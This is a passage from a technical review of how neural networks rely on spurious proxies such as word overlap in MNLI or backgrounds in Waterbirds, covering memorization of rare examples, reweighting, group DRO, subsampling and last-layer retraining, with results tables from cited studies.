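The effect of the exceptions also depends on how long training continues. Tu and colleagues found that BERT base's accuracy on ordinary MNLI and QQP data levelled off after about three epochs, while its accuracy on HANS and PAWS kept rising until about the tenth. BERT base reached 62.5% on HANS in their study, compared with 53.8% in an earlier study with shorter fine-tuning.

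They also tracked the neutral and contradiction pairs in MNLI with at least 80% overlap. The training loss on these pairs took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. Accuracy on held-out pairs of the same kind levelled off around the tenth epoch, compared with the fifth for all held-out pairs. The model had not trained on the held-out pairs, so it must have learned something general rather than only memorizing individual exceptions.

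A plausible explanation is that typical pairs dominate the early updates. Once the network fits them, they contribute little to the loss, and the exceptions account for more of the remaining loss. The 727 full-overlap exceptions are presented about 2,200 times in total over three epochs and about 14,500 times over 20. Developers who stop training when ordinary validation accuracy stops improving may therefore stop before the exceptions have had much effect.

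Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, also found that longer fine-tuning helped on HANS. In an experiment that comes close to testing the effect of more same-distribution data, they fine-tuned BERT base on random subsets of MNLI, adding 10% of the dataset at a time. By Tu and colleagues' count, the number of full-overlap exceptions would have grown from about 70 to about 700. The model still predicted entailment for most HANS pairs, so a tenfold increase in exceptions did not stop it from relying on the proxy.

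That result may not hold in other set-ups, because small differences in the training software changed HANS accuracy a great deal. BERT base averaged 54.0% on HANS with one training program and 69% with another, although its MNLI accuracy was about 84% with both.

### Variation between runs

Chance can matter even when the software and the data are the same, as D'Amour and colleagues' copies of BERT showed. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT base on MNLI for three epochs. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top.

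Their MNLI accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. On the HANS pairs that contradict the general overlap rule, it ranged from 5% to 55%, averaging 28%. On the pairs that only swap subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66%.

McCoy and colleagues attribute the variation to the many solutions that fit the training data about equally well. Correcting the overlap rule would raise MNLI accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, while accuracy differed by up to 1.2 points across the 100 runs. The examples that contradicted the overlap rule affected the loss so little that training did not reliably reach the rule they supported.

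The runs were much more alike on the two narrower versions of the rule. Accuracy on pairs that contradict them ranged from 1% to 14% for unbroken sequences of words and from 3% to 24% for complete grammatical units. So the runs varied most on the version for which MNLI has the most exceptions. Perhaps every run follows the proxy when exceptions are very rare and abandons it when they are plentiful, and chance matters most in between, but three categories are not enough to establish this. Because runs can vary so much, comparing a single model trained on a small dataset with a single model trained on a large one is weak evidence about the effect of the extra data.

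A model may also keep the proxy as a fallback after learning some exceptions. Bhargava and colleagues corrupted letters in 30% of the content words in training pairs on which fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 12 to 36 points on entailment pairs and fell by 8 to 29 points on contradiction pairs, although random damage might be expected to affect every label about equally. The models leaned towards entailment when the sentences were hard to read, even though the damage left fewer matching words.

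### Larger and more recent language models

These results come from models released from 2018 to 2020, which are tiny by current standards. Even among those models, size helped. Bhargava and colleagues found that four versions of BERT smaller than the base model scored between 50% and 52% on HANS, while RoBERTa large reached 82% with the better training program. But the number of parameters did not fully determine the scores. ALBERT base, which has 11 million parameters and reuses the same weights in every layer, reached 69%.

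More recent models still rely on proxies after ordinary fine-tuning. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models and a Gemma 3 model (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) on unmodified versions of MNLI, QQP and two other datasets. The models remained less accurate on pairs that contradict the proxy than on pairs that fit it. They also tested a perfectly correlated proxy by adding a marker to every negative film review but no positive ones. On a test set balanced between groups, the smallest Qwen model's accuracy fell from about 87% before fine-tuning to about 51% after. The model could already do the task, but with no exceptions in the training data, fine-tuning made it rely on the marker instead.

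Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, found something similar with Llama-2-7B. They first fine-tuned the model on MNLI, then on further pairs written by another copy of Llama. In one version of this additional data, every entailment pair had full word overlap and no other pair did. Accuracy on the HANS pairs that contradict the overlap rule fell towards zero, so the model lost whatever it had learned from MNLI's exceptions. This changed the data more than deleting the exceptions would have, because only 1.6% of MNLI's entailment pairs have full overlap.

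The unfiltered synthetic data did less damage. About 0.12% of its pairs were exceptions to the overlap rule, compared with 0.06% of MNLI pairs counted the same way. But the rule applied to a larger share of the synthetic pairs, and it was wrong on 8% of the pairs it applied to, compared with 10% in MNLI. A dataset can therefore have a higher α and still give slightly weaker evidence against a proxy where the proxy applies. In most set-ups, further training on original MNLI pairs raised HANS accuracy more, or lowered it less, than training on synthetic pairs.

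Even frequent contradictions do not always stop a model from relying on a proxy. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose among five diagnoses. Some case descriptions included an early suggestion, which was right in 70% of those training cases and wrong in 30%. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model was right on 65.8% of test cases without a suggestion, but on only 37.0% of the same cases with a misleading one. Since the suggestions in training were right more often than the model's own diagnoses, relying on them probably lowered its training loss. As with the ink marks around skin lesions, more data of the same kind would not necessarily reduce this reliance. A method that also trained the model on a written instruction to treat suggestions as hypotheses raised accuracy on cases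 with misleading suggestions to 45.2%.

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of the proxy. They trained Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters on data in which either 10% or 90% of examples had a misleading pattern, such as an irrelevant date in every correct answer. The higher share sharply reduced accuracy on some tasks, but it made little difference to arithmetic, and results were occasionally slightly better with it. Like the debiasing benchmarks, this experiment changed the mix of examples rather than the amount of data.

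### SpuriVerse

Most of these experiments test one proxy at a time, in a dataset small enough to count. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for proxies in vision-language models, which answer questions about images after training on web-scale data. They began with 11,225 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and human reviewers selected errors that a misleading cue seemed to explain, such as an umbrella in a sunny scene leading the model to answer "rainy". The team then generated images with and without each cue, and kept the cases where the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. This left 124 correlations, each with one original question and ten synthetic images.

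The best of the 15 models scored 37.9% on the original questions, below the 40.7% that random guessing would average. The same models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. The selection of questions exaggerates this gap, because GPT-4o had already got every original question wrong. The best model scored 51.5% on the synthetic images with the cue. The web surely contains many photographs of umbrellas in sunshine, so these proxies are probably imperfectly correlated, but nobody has counted the exceptions in the models' training data.

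Yang and colleagues also tested whether examples that contradict some proxies help with others. They fine-tuned two models on about 70% of the correlations and tested them on correlations absent from the fine-tuning data.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama, misleading cue | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, misleading cue | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
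| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original questions with a misleading cue | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Synthetic images with a misleading cue | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Synthetic and ordinary mixed | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Training on ordinary questions helped one model a little and the other not at all. Training on examples with misleading cues improved both models, even on unfamiliar cues. When the team raised the share of correlations with misleading cues from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points, accuracy rose on unfamiliar cues but fell on ordinary questions.

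Yang and colleagues interpret the models' worse results on ordinary questions as a sign that they depend on shortcuts for much of their normal performance. Another possible explanation is that the models learned to reject whatever answer the most striking cue suggests. If every fine-tuning example has a striking cue that points to a wrong answer, that rule is a perfectly correlated proxy in the fine-tuning data. It would fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right.

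## Why networks memorize rare examples, and why upweighting them can fail

A network can classify every separating example in its training set correctly and still follow the proxy on new ones if it *memorizes* the training examples, meaning that it fits each one through incidental details. A network that recognizes one cow on sand by the pattern of pebbles around it gets that photograph right, but its predictions for other cows on sand don't change.

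### A core feature, a proxy and noise

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, using a small classification problem with labels y = +1 and y = −1, say cow and camel. Each input has three parts. The core feature is a number that varies around y and stands for the animal. The proxy feature varies around a number a, which stands for the background and equals y in 90% of training examples but only half of test examples. The researchers made the proxy feature five times as large as the core feature so that the classifier would learn it sooner. The third part is random noise that differs in every example, like the irrelevant pixels in a photograph.

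Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts each weight to reduce the loss. In a linear classifier, if one feature is five times as large as another, its weight gets an adjustment five times as large, and that adjustment is then multiplied by the larger feature, so the effect on the output is 25 times as large. The background is misleading in 10% of examples, which reduces this advantage, so the proxy's influence initially grows about 20 times as fast as the core feature's.

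Without the noise, the classifier relies on the proxy at first and soon gets nearly all the ordinary examples right. Most of the remaining loss then comes from the separating examples. The classifier can reduce that loss only by giving the core feature more weight relative to the proxy, and it ends up getting new examples of both kinds right.

With the noise, training begins the same way but ends differently. Random vectors with many entries are nearly at right angles to one another, so changing the weights along one example's noise corrects that example and hardly affects the others. The classifier can therefore fit the separating examples one at a time. The training loss then falls to zero and the gradients shrink with it, so nothing pushes the classifier towards the core feature, and it gets new separating examples wrong.

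Bayat and colleagues proved a version of this for linear classifiers as the number of examples n goes to infinity and the penalty on large weights goes to zero. The classifier fits all its training data with or without noise, but on new inputs it predicts the label if there is no noise and the background if there is noise. The result with noise requires the number of noise dimensions d to grow faster than log n, and the proxy to be large compared with σ√(d/m), where σ is the size of the noise and m is the number of examples that fit the proxy. At fixed d, more data of the same kind raises m, which makes the condition on the proxy easier to meet.

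Memorization is not always harmful. The harm comes from memorizing examples that the intended rule would have explained. In a regression task with errors in the training targets, Bayat and colleagues found that a model given very small noise features learned the true curve and used the noise features only to fit the errors. When they made the noise features ten times larger, the model learned only part of the curve and used the noise features to fit much of the rest.

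One way to look for memorization in a real network is to estimate how much the probability of an example's correct label would drop if that example were missing from the training set. On Waterbirds, a dataset of photographs of birds on land and water backgrounds, the estimated drop was larger for birds on the unusual background than for the others.

### Reweighting in small and large networks

Because separating examples contribute so little to the average loss, an obvious remedy is to make them count for more. *Reweighting* divides the loss on each example by its group's share of the data, p_g:

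(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ) / p_g(i)

Every group then contributes equally. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the largest group has 71,629 training images and the smallest, blond men, has 1,387. Each image of a blond man therefore counts about 52 times as much as an image from the largest group.

In their study of model size, Sagawa and colleagues trained networks with this objective on two datasets. On CelebA, they varied the width of a ten-layer image network up to 96 times the smallest width. On Waterbirds, they took fixed features from a pretrained network, formed between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of them, and trained a linear classifier on those combinations.

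| Dataset | Best size | Worst-group training error at that size | Worst-group test error at that size | Worst-group test error once the model fits all training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 combinations | 17.7% | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

The large models had lower average test error than the small ones. They also classified every training photograph of a blond man correctly but misclassified most new ones. Without reweighting, worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds at every model size. So reweighting helped a great deal when the network was too small to fit all the training data, and much less in larger networks.

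Sagawa and colleagues used a synthetic dataset to help isolate the cause. It had 3,000 examples, of which 10% were separating, and its core features were much noisier than its proxy features. Worst-group error was 28.5% at the best model size and about 55% in very large models. When they replaced the proxy features with noise, or made half the examples separating, large models did best. Increasing model size raised worst-group error only when separating examples were rare and the proxy features were informative enough relative to the core features.

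### Why the weights stop mattering

Suppose a linear classifier gives each input x the score w·x and uses the score's sign to predict the label y, which is +1 or −1. The *margin* of an example is y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), is close to e^(−margin) when the margin is large.

If some w classifies every training example correctly, doubling w doubles every margin and reduces the loss further. The loss therefore has no minimum at any finite w, and training keeps lengthening w. Only its direction affects the predictions. Write w = s·u, where u has length 1 and s is the scale, and let mᵢ = yᵢ(u·xᵢ). An example with weight ωᵢ then has a loss of about

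ωᵢ e^(−s·mᵢ) = e^(−(s·mᵢ − ln ωᵢ))

A weight of 52 thus has the same effect as subtracting ln 52, or about 4, from s·mᵢ. When s is 10, this is equivalent to reducing mᵢ by 0.4, which may change the classifier considerably. When s is 1,000, it is equivalent to a reduction of only 0.004. As s grows, the examples with the smallest mᵢ dominate the total loss, and u approaches the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible:

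max over u of length 1 of minᵢ yᵢ(u·xᵢ)

When a model can fit every example, reweighted and ordinary training both approach the *max-margin classifier*, because its definition does not include the example weights. The weights do change the result for a small model that can't fit every example, because its loss reaches a minimum at finite parameter values.

The argument depends on how the loss shrinks as the margin grows. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that earlier demonstrations of this failure all used losses that shrink exponentially. If the loss shrank like 1/margin instead, a weight of ω would have the same effect as dividing the margin by ω, however large the margin, so the weight's effect would not fade.

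A strong penalty on large weights also preserves the effect of reweighting, because it limits s. When Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty enough that large reweighted networks no longer fitted all their training data, worst-group error fell and average error rose. With ordinary training, the stronger penalty did not help the worst group.

Reweighting can also work if training stops early. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without reweighting, the network learned to distinguish the two common digits by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits only around step 183. With reweighting, it improved on all these distinctions together and had learned most of them by step 70.

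They explain this with a simplified model in which training can adjust each example's internal representation freely. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the model learns to distinguish the common classes about √R times sooner, or about three times when R = 10. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size remove the delay, but the model reaches the same final state with or without them. These results are about rare classes, not proxies, but they show how reweighting can help early in training and make no difference at the end. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) similarly found that reweighted models sometimes got worse over long training runs. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) summarizes research showing that loss weights affect larger models less than smaller ones.

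### The cost of each solution in weights

Reweighting has no effect in the limit, but this does not explain why the max-margin classifier uses the proxy. Sagawa and colleagues explain it by comparing the squared length of the w that each solution needs to give every training example a margin of at least 1. This comparison is relevant because the max-margin direction is the direction of the smallest such w.

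In the model, each example has one core number, one proxy number and N noise numbers. When N is large, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly at right angles to each other and have about the same length, σ. Using an example's noise to raise its margin by c then adds about c²/σ² to the squared norm of the weights.

A classifier that uses the proxy can give all the ordinary examples a sufficient margin with a single moderate weight, because the proxy has almost no noise of its own. It then has to memorize only the separating examples. A classifier that uses the core feature treats all groups alike, but because that feature is noisy, a constant fraction of all examples fall short of the required margin, and it has to memorize those. For some constants c₁, c₂ and c₃, Sagawa and colleagues prove that

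cost of the best classifier that uses only the proxy ≤ c₁ + c₂ n_min/σ²

cost of any classifier that uses only the core feature ≥ c₃ n/σ²

where n_min is the number of separating examples.

For a rough estimate, suppose the noise vectors have length 1, the proxy is exactly +1 or −1, and the core number has a standard deviation of 1 around the label. The proxy gives a separating example a margin of −1, so memorization has to add 2, which takes a squared weight norm of 4. The core number has the wrong sign in 16% of all examples and is too small in many others. Even with the best weight on the core number, memorization takes an average squared norm of about 0.46 per example across the whole dataset. Using the proxy alone therefore requires a smaller total squared norm than using the core feature alone as long as fewer than about 13% of the examples are separating.

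The full theorem also covers classifiers that mix the two features, under stricter conditions. Suppose at most one example in 2,001 is separating, the proxy has almost no noise, and the core feature is noisy enough. Then a large enough model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. A reweighted model without noise features can keep that error below one quarter.

This comparison is a reason to try *subsampling*, which discards examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size, as Chatterji and colleagues' method did. For CelebA this leaves four groups of 1,387, or 3.4% of the training data. Half of the remaining examples are separating, so the proxy no longer predicts the label, and a classifier that relied on it would have to memorize half of the subset. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted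 network trained on everything. Their average errors were similar, at 11.1% and 11.3%, but the best ordinarily trained network averaged 4.6%, so the improvement for blond men came with more errors on other groups.

Subsampling can also help by making class sizes equal. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) considers two classes of unequal size. A max-margin boundary depends on the most extreme examples, and the furthest of p draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 ln p) standard deviations from the centre. That is 5.3 for a million examples but only 3.7 for a thousand, so the larger class pushes the boundary towards the smaller one. Equal class sizes remove this effect. If the data are uniformly distributed, and so have no long tails, the boundary stays centred even when the class sizes differ. For bell-curve data, adding more examples in the same proportions would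 help slightly, because the gap between the two distances falls from about 1.5 to 1.3 standard deviations when both classes grow a hundredfold.

### More data at the same separating fraction

Sagawa and colleagues did not test what happens when n grows while the separating fraction α stays fixed, but their bounds suggest an answer. Since n_min is about αn, both costs grow in proportion to n. With the rough numbers above and α = 0.1%, the costs are:

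| Examples (n) | Separating examples | Cost of using the proxy | Cost of using the core feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 41 | 4,600 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 4,000 | 462,000 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 400,000 | 46 million |

The proxy's penalty is less than a hundredth of the alternative's at every size, so more data of the same kind doesn't necessarily change which solution training leads to, even though it adds many examples that contradict the proxy.

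This inference holds only if the model grows with the dataset, so that it can still memorize whatever the chosen rule fails to explain. Training must also continue until the model fits every training example, without a strong penalty on large weights, and the core feature must stay as noisy as before. In practice, a network often learns better features from more data. If the dataset outgrows the model, memorization becomes harder and reweighting can work again. That alone would not fix ordinary training, which also did poorly in small models.

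The noise in the core feature is crucial, because without it more data from the same distribution does remove the proxy. Suppose the core feature has no noise and the proxy is five times as large, as in the example from Bayat and colleagues. Let L be the squared length of each noise vector. Using the core feature alone requires a squared weight norm of 1 at any dataset size, while using the proxy alone requires 1/25 + 4n_min/L. The classifier with the smallest norm mixes the two, and it gets new separating examples right once n_min exceeds about 0.24L. If L is 1,000, that means 240 separating examples, or 240,000 examples in total at α = 0.1%.

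Many real tasks seem closer to this second case, since a cow's shape is enough to identify it. But Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) showed in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that a max-margin classifier can rely on a proxy even when the core features completely determine the label. They trained a classifier to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, using enough features of the digits to separate the two classes perfectly, plus one extra number representing a background colour. Accuracy on images with the colours reversed still fell steadily as they strengthened the correlation between colour and class in training.

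Their explanation is that varied inputs require larger weights as the number of examples grows, even without label noise. Using the colour for the majority and the digit features for only a small minority therefore takes smaller weights than fitting every example through the digit features. If the required weights grew as some power of n, the ratio between the weights needed to fit the minority and those needed to fit every example through the digits would again depend only on α. If they levelled off, enough data would favour the digits.

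Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, published an experiment that gives a more direct test, though it had another purpose. They trained networks on full datasets and on random tenths of them. A random tenth has about the same α as the full dataset, so the comparison shows the effect of ten times as much data of the same kind. They balanced the classes but otherwise used ordinary training.

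| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, random tenth | Worst-group accuracy, full dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.2% | 81.2% |
| Coloured digits (α = 0.5%) | 1.8% | 56.6% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 66.0% | 73.2% |
| UrbanCars-B | 51.1% | 66.0% |

Worst-group accuracy rose on all four datasets. On Waterbirds, average accuracy rose by only 1.3 percentage points, from 96.7% to 98.0%, so general improvement can't explain the 19-point gain for the worst group. The inference from the linear model therefore describes these networks poorly, perhaps because the object in the picture nearly determines the label and more data improves the features. The datasets are small, and a tenth of Waterbirds has only about 24 separating examples. The results don't show whether a further tenfold increase would help as much.

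The ColoredMNIST experiment in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* supports the same conclusion, since most of the harm from misleading colours disappeared between 500 and 2,000 examples. However, the paper also constructs datasets in which an exhaustive search could find the intended feature from a moderate number of examples but no efficient algorithm could, assuming that a related search problem is hard. These are worst cases built for the proof, and they show only that practical training may not find the intended feature even when the data contain enough evidence for it.

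### Larger pretrained networks

Despite the harm that Sagawa and colleagues found in large models, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) recommend larger models for developers who don't know which examples belong to which group. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, they used ordinary training and varied the depth and width of several image networks and BERT. Larger pretrained models did better on the worst group in Waterbirds and MNLI. Replacing a pretrained 18-layer network with a 152-layer one reduced worst-group error on Waterbirds by about 18%. Size made no clear difference on two CelebA tasks or for networks trained from scratch.

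The results are compatible because the experiments compared different things. In the earlier study, Sagawa and colleagues found that large models did worse than small ones under reweighting, which worked well for the small models. Under ordinary training, they also found poor worst-group error at every size, so large models can be "no worse" than small ones because all of them do badly. When Pham and colleagues repeated the Waterbirds experiment with random combinations of features, worst-group error stayed around 50% for all models with more than 1,000 combinations.

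Pham and colleagues also trained their models until they fitted nearly all the training data, so even the smaller ones could probably memorize the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues compared models that could memorize the exceptions with models that could not.

Pretraining is another difference. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues enlarged the model by adding random combinations of the same fixed features, which made memorization easier without improving the representation of birds. A larger pretrained network can also memorize more, but it probably has better features too. Better features would make the core feature less noisy, leaving fewer examples to memorize under the intended rule. That would explain why size helped pretrained networks more than networks trained from scratch, and it fits the earlier finding that pretraining helped language models learn from a few exceptions.

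### Where networks store the exceptions

If a network memorizes separating examples, it may be possible to find the parts responsible. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trained a 50-layer network on Waterbirds and disabled one to three of its neurons (here, whole channels of an image filter). It chose the neurons whose weights had the largest effect on a group's loss, or those with the largest weights.

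Disabling these neurons changed training accuracy by up to 12 percentage points for the minority groups, but by at most 2.2 points for the majority groups. Test accuracy on the minority groups stayed fairly stable, which suggests the neurons helped the network fit particular training images rather than recognize birds in general. The influential neurons were spread over several early layers, not confined to the last few.

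The evidence that these neurons specialize in minority examples is weaker than it looks in percentages, because the groups differ so much in size. In the larger minority group, which has only 184 training images, 12 points is at most 22 images, and 2.2 points is at least as many in the smaller majority group, which has 1,057. The network was also far from memorizing all its training images, since it correctly classified only 48% of landbirds on water in training, compared with 36% in testing.

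In *FairDropout*, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) instead examined individual photographs, using 100 CelebA images of blond men and 100 from other groups. For each image, they removed neurons one at a time until the network's prediction changed, choosing neurons whose removal had little effect on a random batch of other images. Predictions for blond men changed after considerably fewer removals. This could mean that the network relied on a few dedicated neurons for those images, but it would also happen if its predictions for them were less confident.

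They then tested each set of removals on new images. In about 75% of cases, removing the neurons tied to a training image of a blond man raised test accuracy for the worst group. We would not expect this from low confidence alone, so it is better evidence that memorization interferes with generalization.

### Using memorization to reduce reliance on a proxy

Nanfack and Belilovsky developed a method called FairDropout from this finding. It divides the neurons in one layer into a shared set, which is active for every example, and a reserve for memorization. Each training example also gets its own fixed random selection of reserve neurons, which the network can use to memorize that example. The method switches off the whole reserve at test time. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was about 45% with the reserve on and about 80% with it off. The gain on CelebA was smaller in a broader comparison,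 where the researchers chose settings without group labels.

Bayat and colleagues instead look for examples that a network gets right only after training on them. They train two networks on random halves of the data and have each predict the labels of the other half, which it can't have memorized. The main network then trains on all the data, with the logarithms of these held-out probabilities added to its own scores after some calibration. If the held-out prediction gives a cow on sand only a 5% chance of being a cow, the main network starts ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, behind on that example and needs stronger evidence for "cow". It starts ahead when the cow is on grass, so it gains little by learning the background again.

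An added score of this kind works much like a weight on the loss, as the equation for reweighting shows. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* notes that such corrections also lose their effect without early stopping or a penalty on large network weights. Bayat and colleagues do stop early, once worst-group accuracy on validation data no longer improves. If they lack group labels, they infer the groups from mistakes on held-out data.

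Fazla and Hashemi use memorization to choose which data to keep. They first train a deliberately biased network by giving more weight to the examples that are already easy for it. They then train a second network with the first one's predictions added to its scores, which pushes it towards the core features. They estimate how much each network has to memorize an example from the example's average loss over training, which takes little compute. They keep examples that were hard for the biased network, which are mostly separating examples, and fill the remaining places with ordinary ones according to how hard those were for the second network. Finally, they train a new network in the ordinary way on the selected tenth of the data.

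The table gives worst-group accuracy for ordinary training and for each method, without group labels in training or validation.

| Method | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, with method | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, with method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out predictions (Bayat and colleagues) | 66.4% | 88.1% | 54.3% | 89.9% |
| FairDropout (Nanfack and Belilovsky) | 57.6% | 77.8% | 69.1% | 75.6% |
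| Selected tenth (Fazla and Hashemi) | 81.2% | 91.9% | not tested | not tested |

The results for ordinary training on Waterbirds differ by almost 24 points between studies, which is more than any method gained on that dataset, so we can't use the table to rank the methods. You et al. reported gains of 17 points on Waterbirds and 11 on CelebA from fine-tuning a network to produce similar internal features with and without its most influential neurons. They used group labels to choose the best version of the network, which makes their task easier.

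The selected tenth also shows how much a dataset's composition can matter compared with its size. On Waterbirds it gave better worst-group accuracy than the full dataset, while a random tenth did much worse. A random tenth balanced with the true group labels reached 92.7%, about the same as the selected tenth. Average accuracy fell from 98.0% with the full dataset to 92.8% with the selected tenth, because the background is still a useful clue for most of the birds.

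## What reweighting and retraining methods recover

If a method raises worst-group accuracy without new examples, the training data must have contained information about the intended goal that ordinary training did not use. But the size of the gain can be misleading, because most such methods also use *group labels*, which record whether each example has the proxy feature. Someone has to identify the proxy first and then label it, either throughout the training data or in a smaller validation set used to choose settings.

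### Minimizing the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over h of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where n_g is the number of training examples in group g. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises it while that group's loss is high, and updates the network on the weighted loss. Reweighting by group size fixes the weights in advance, but group DRO gives a small group little extra weight if the network already handles it well. It needs a group label for every training example.

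Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with ordinary training on three datasets. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| Training | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, ordinary | MultiNLI, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | no benefit | no benefit |
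| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, both methods fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group. Group DRO then has almost no loss left to redistribute. Reweighting has the same weakness in networks that memorize their training data.

With a strong penalty or early stopping, the network cannot fit every training example, and ordinary training and group DRO fail to fit different ones. In the early-stopped CelebA runs, ordinary training classified 14.2% of the worst group's training images correctly, and group DRO classified 85.1% correctly. Group DRO's average test accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower. Both methods used the same pretrained network and the same 1,387 training photographs of blond men, which were enough for group DRO to classify about 88% of new photographs of blond men correctly.

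### Balancing the groups

Much simpler methods do nearly as well. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues tested reweighting and subsampling, each by class and by group. Their version of reweighting draws examples from small groups more often, which on average has the same effect as multiplying the loss on those examples. They also used the CivilComments dataset, where the task is to recognize toxic online comments and the proxy is a mention of a demographic identity.

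| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Class reweighting | no | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Class subsampling | no | 82.4% | 79.9% | 64.9% | 51.2% |
| Group reweighting | yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Group subsampling | yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
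| Group DRO | yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the combination and stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Ordinary training then reached 79.7% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, almost twice its score in the comparison by Sagawa and colleagues. Well-chosen settings can apparently recover much of the unused information without any change to the loss, but choosing them this way required group labels for the validation data.

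When Idrissi and colleagues trained without early stopping or a strong penalty, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for group reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO, but by only 1.5 for group subsampling. They point out that early-stopped reweighting is a kind of subsampling. In one pass through CelebA with equal draws from each group, each photograph of a blond man is drawn about 29 times, while only about 44% of the photographs in the two largest groups are drawn at all. As training continues, the rest are drawn too, and reweighting no longer resembles subsampling.

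Because subsampling did so well while discarding most of the data, Idrissi and colleagues question the advice to "just collect more data" when worst-group accuracy is the aim. Their result shows that most of the discarded examples were not needed on these benchmarks. More data could still help, because a larger sample from the same source would also enlarge the smallest group, whose size limits the balanced subset.

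On MultiNLI, subsampling reached only 68.9%, while group DRO reached 78.0%. The proxy in this dataset is a negation word in the second sentence, which appears in only about 7% of training pairs. Subsampling balances the six groups by cutting each to 1,521 pairs, which discards over 95% of the data, most of which had no negation word to mislead the model. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that group DRO does better because it can correct a mild proxy without removing the correlation entirely. Task difficulty probably matters too. CelebA loses a similar share of its data, but a pretrained network needs far fewer examples to recognize blond hair than to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

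### Retraining only the last layer

A classifier's last layer computes a weighted sum of the features that its earlier layers extract. A network that follows a proxy might have failed to represent the intended feature, or it might represent that feature well but give it too little weight in the last layer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that the problem is often the last layer's weights.

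Researchers trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. They tested each network on images of birds with backgrounds and on images of birds against plain grey.

| Background matches bird in training | Worst-group accuracy with backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
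| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

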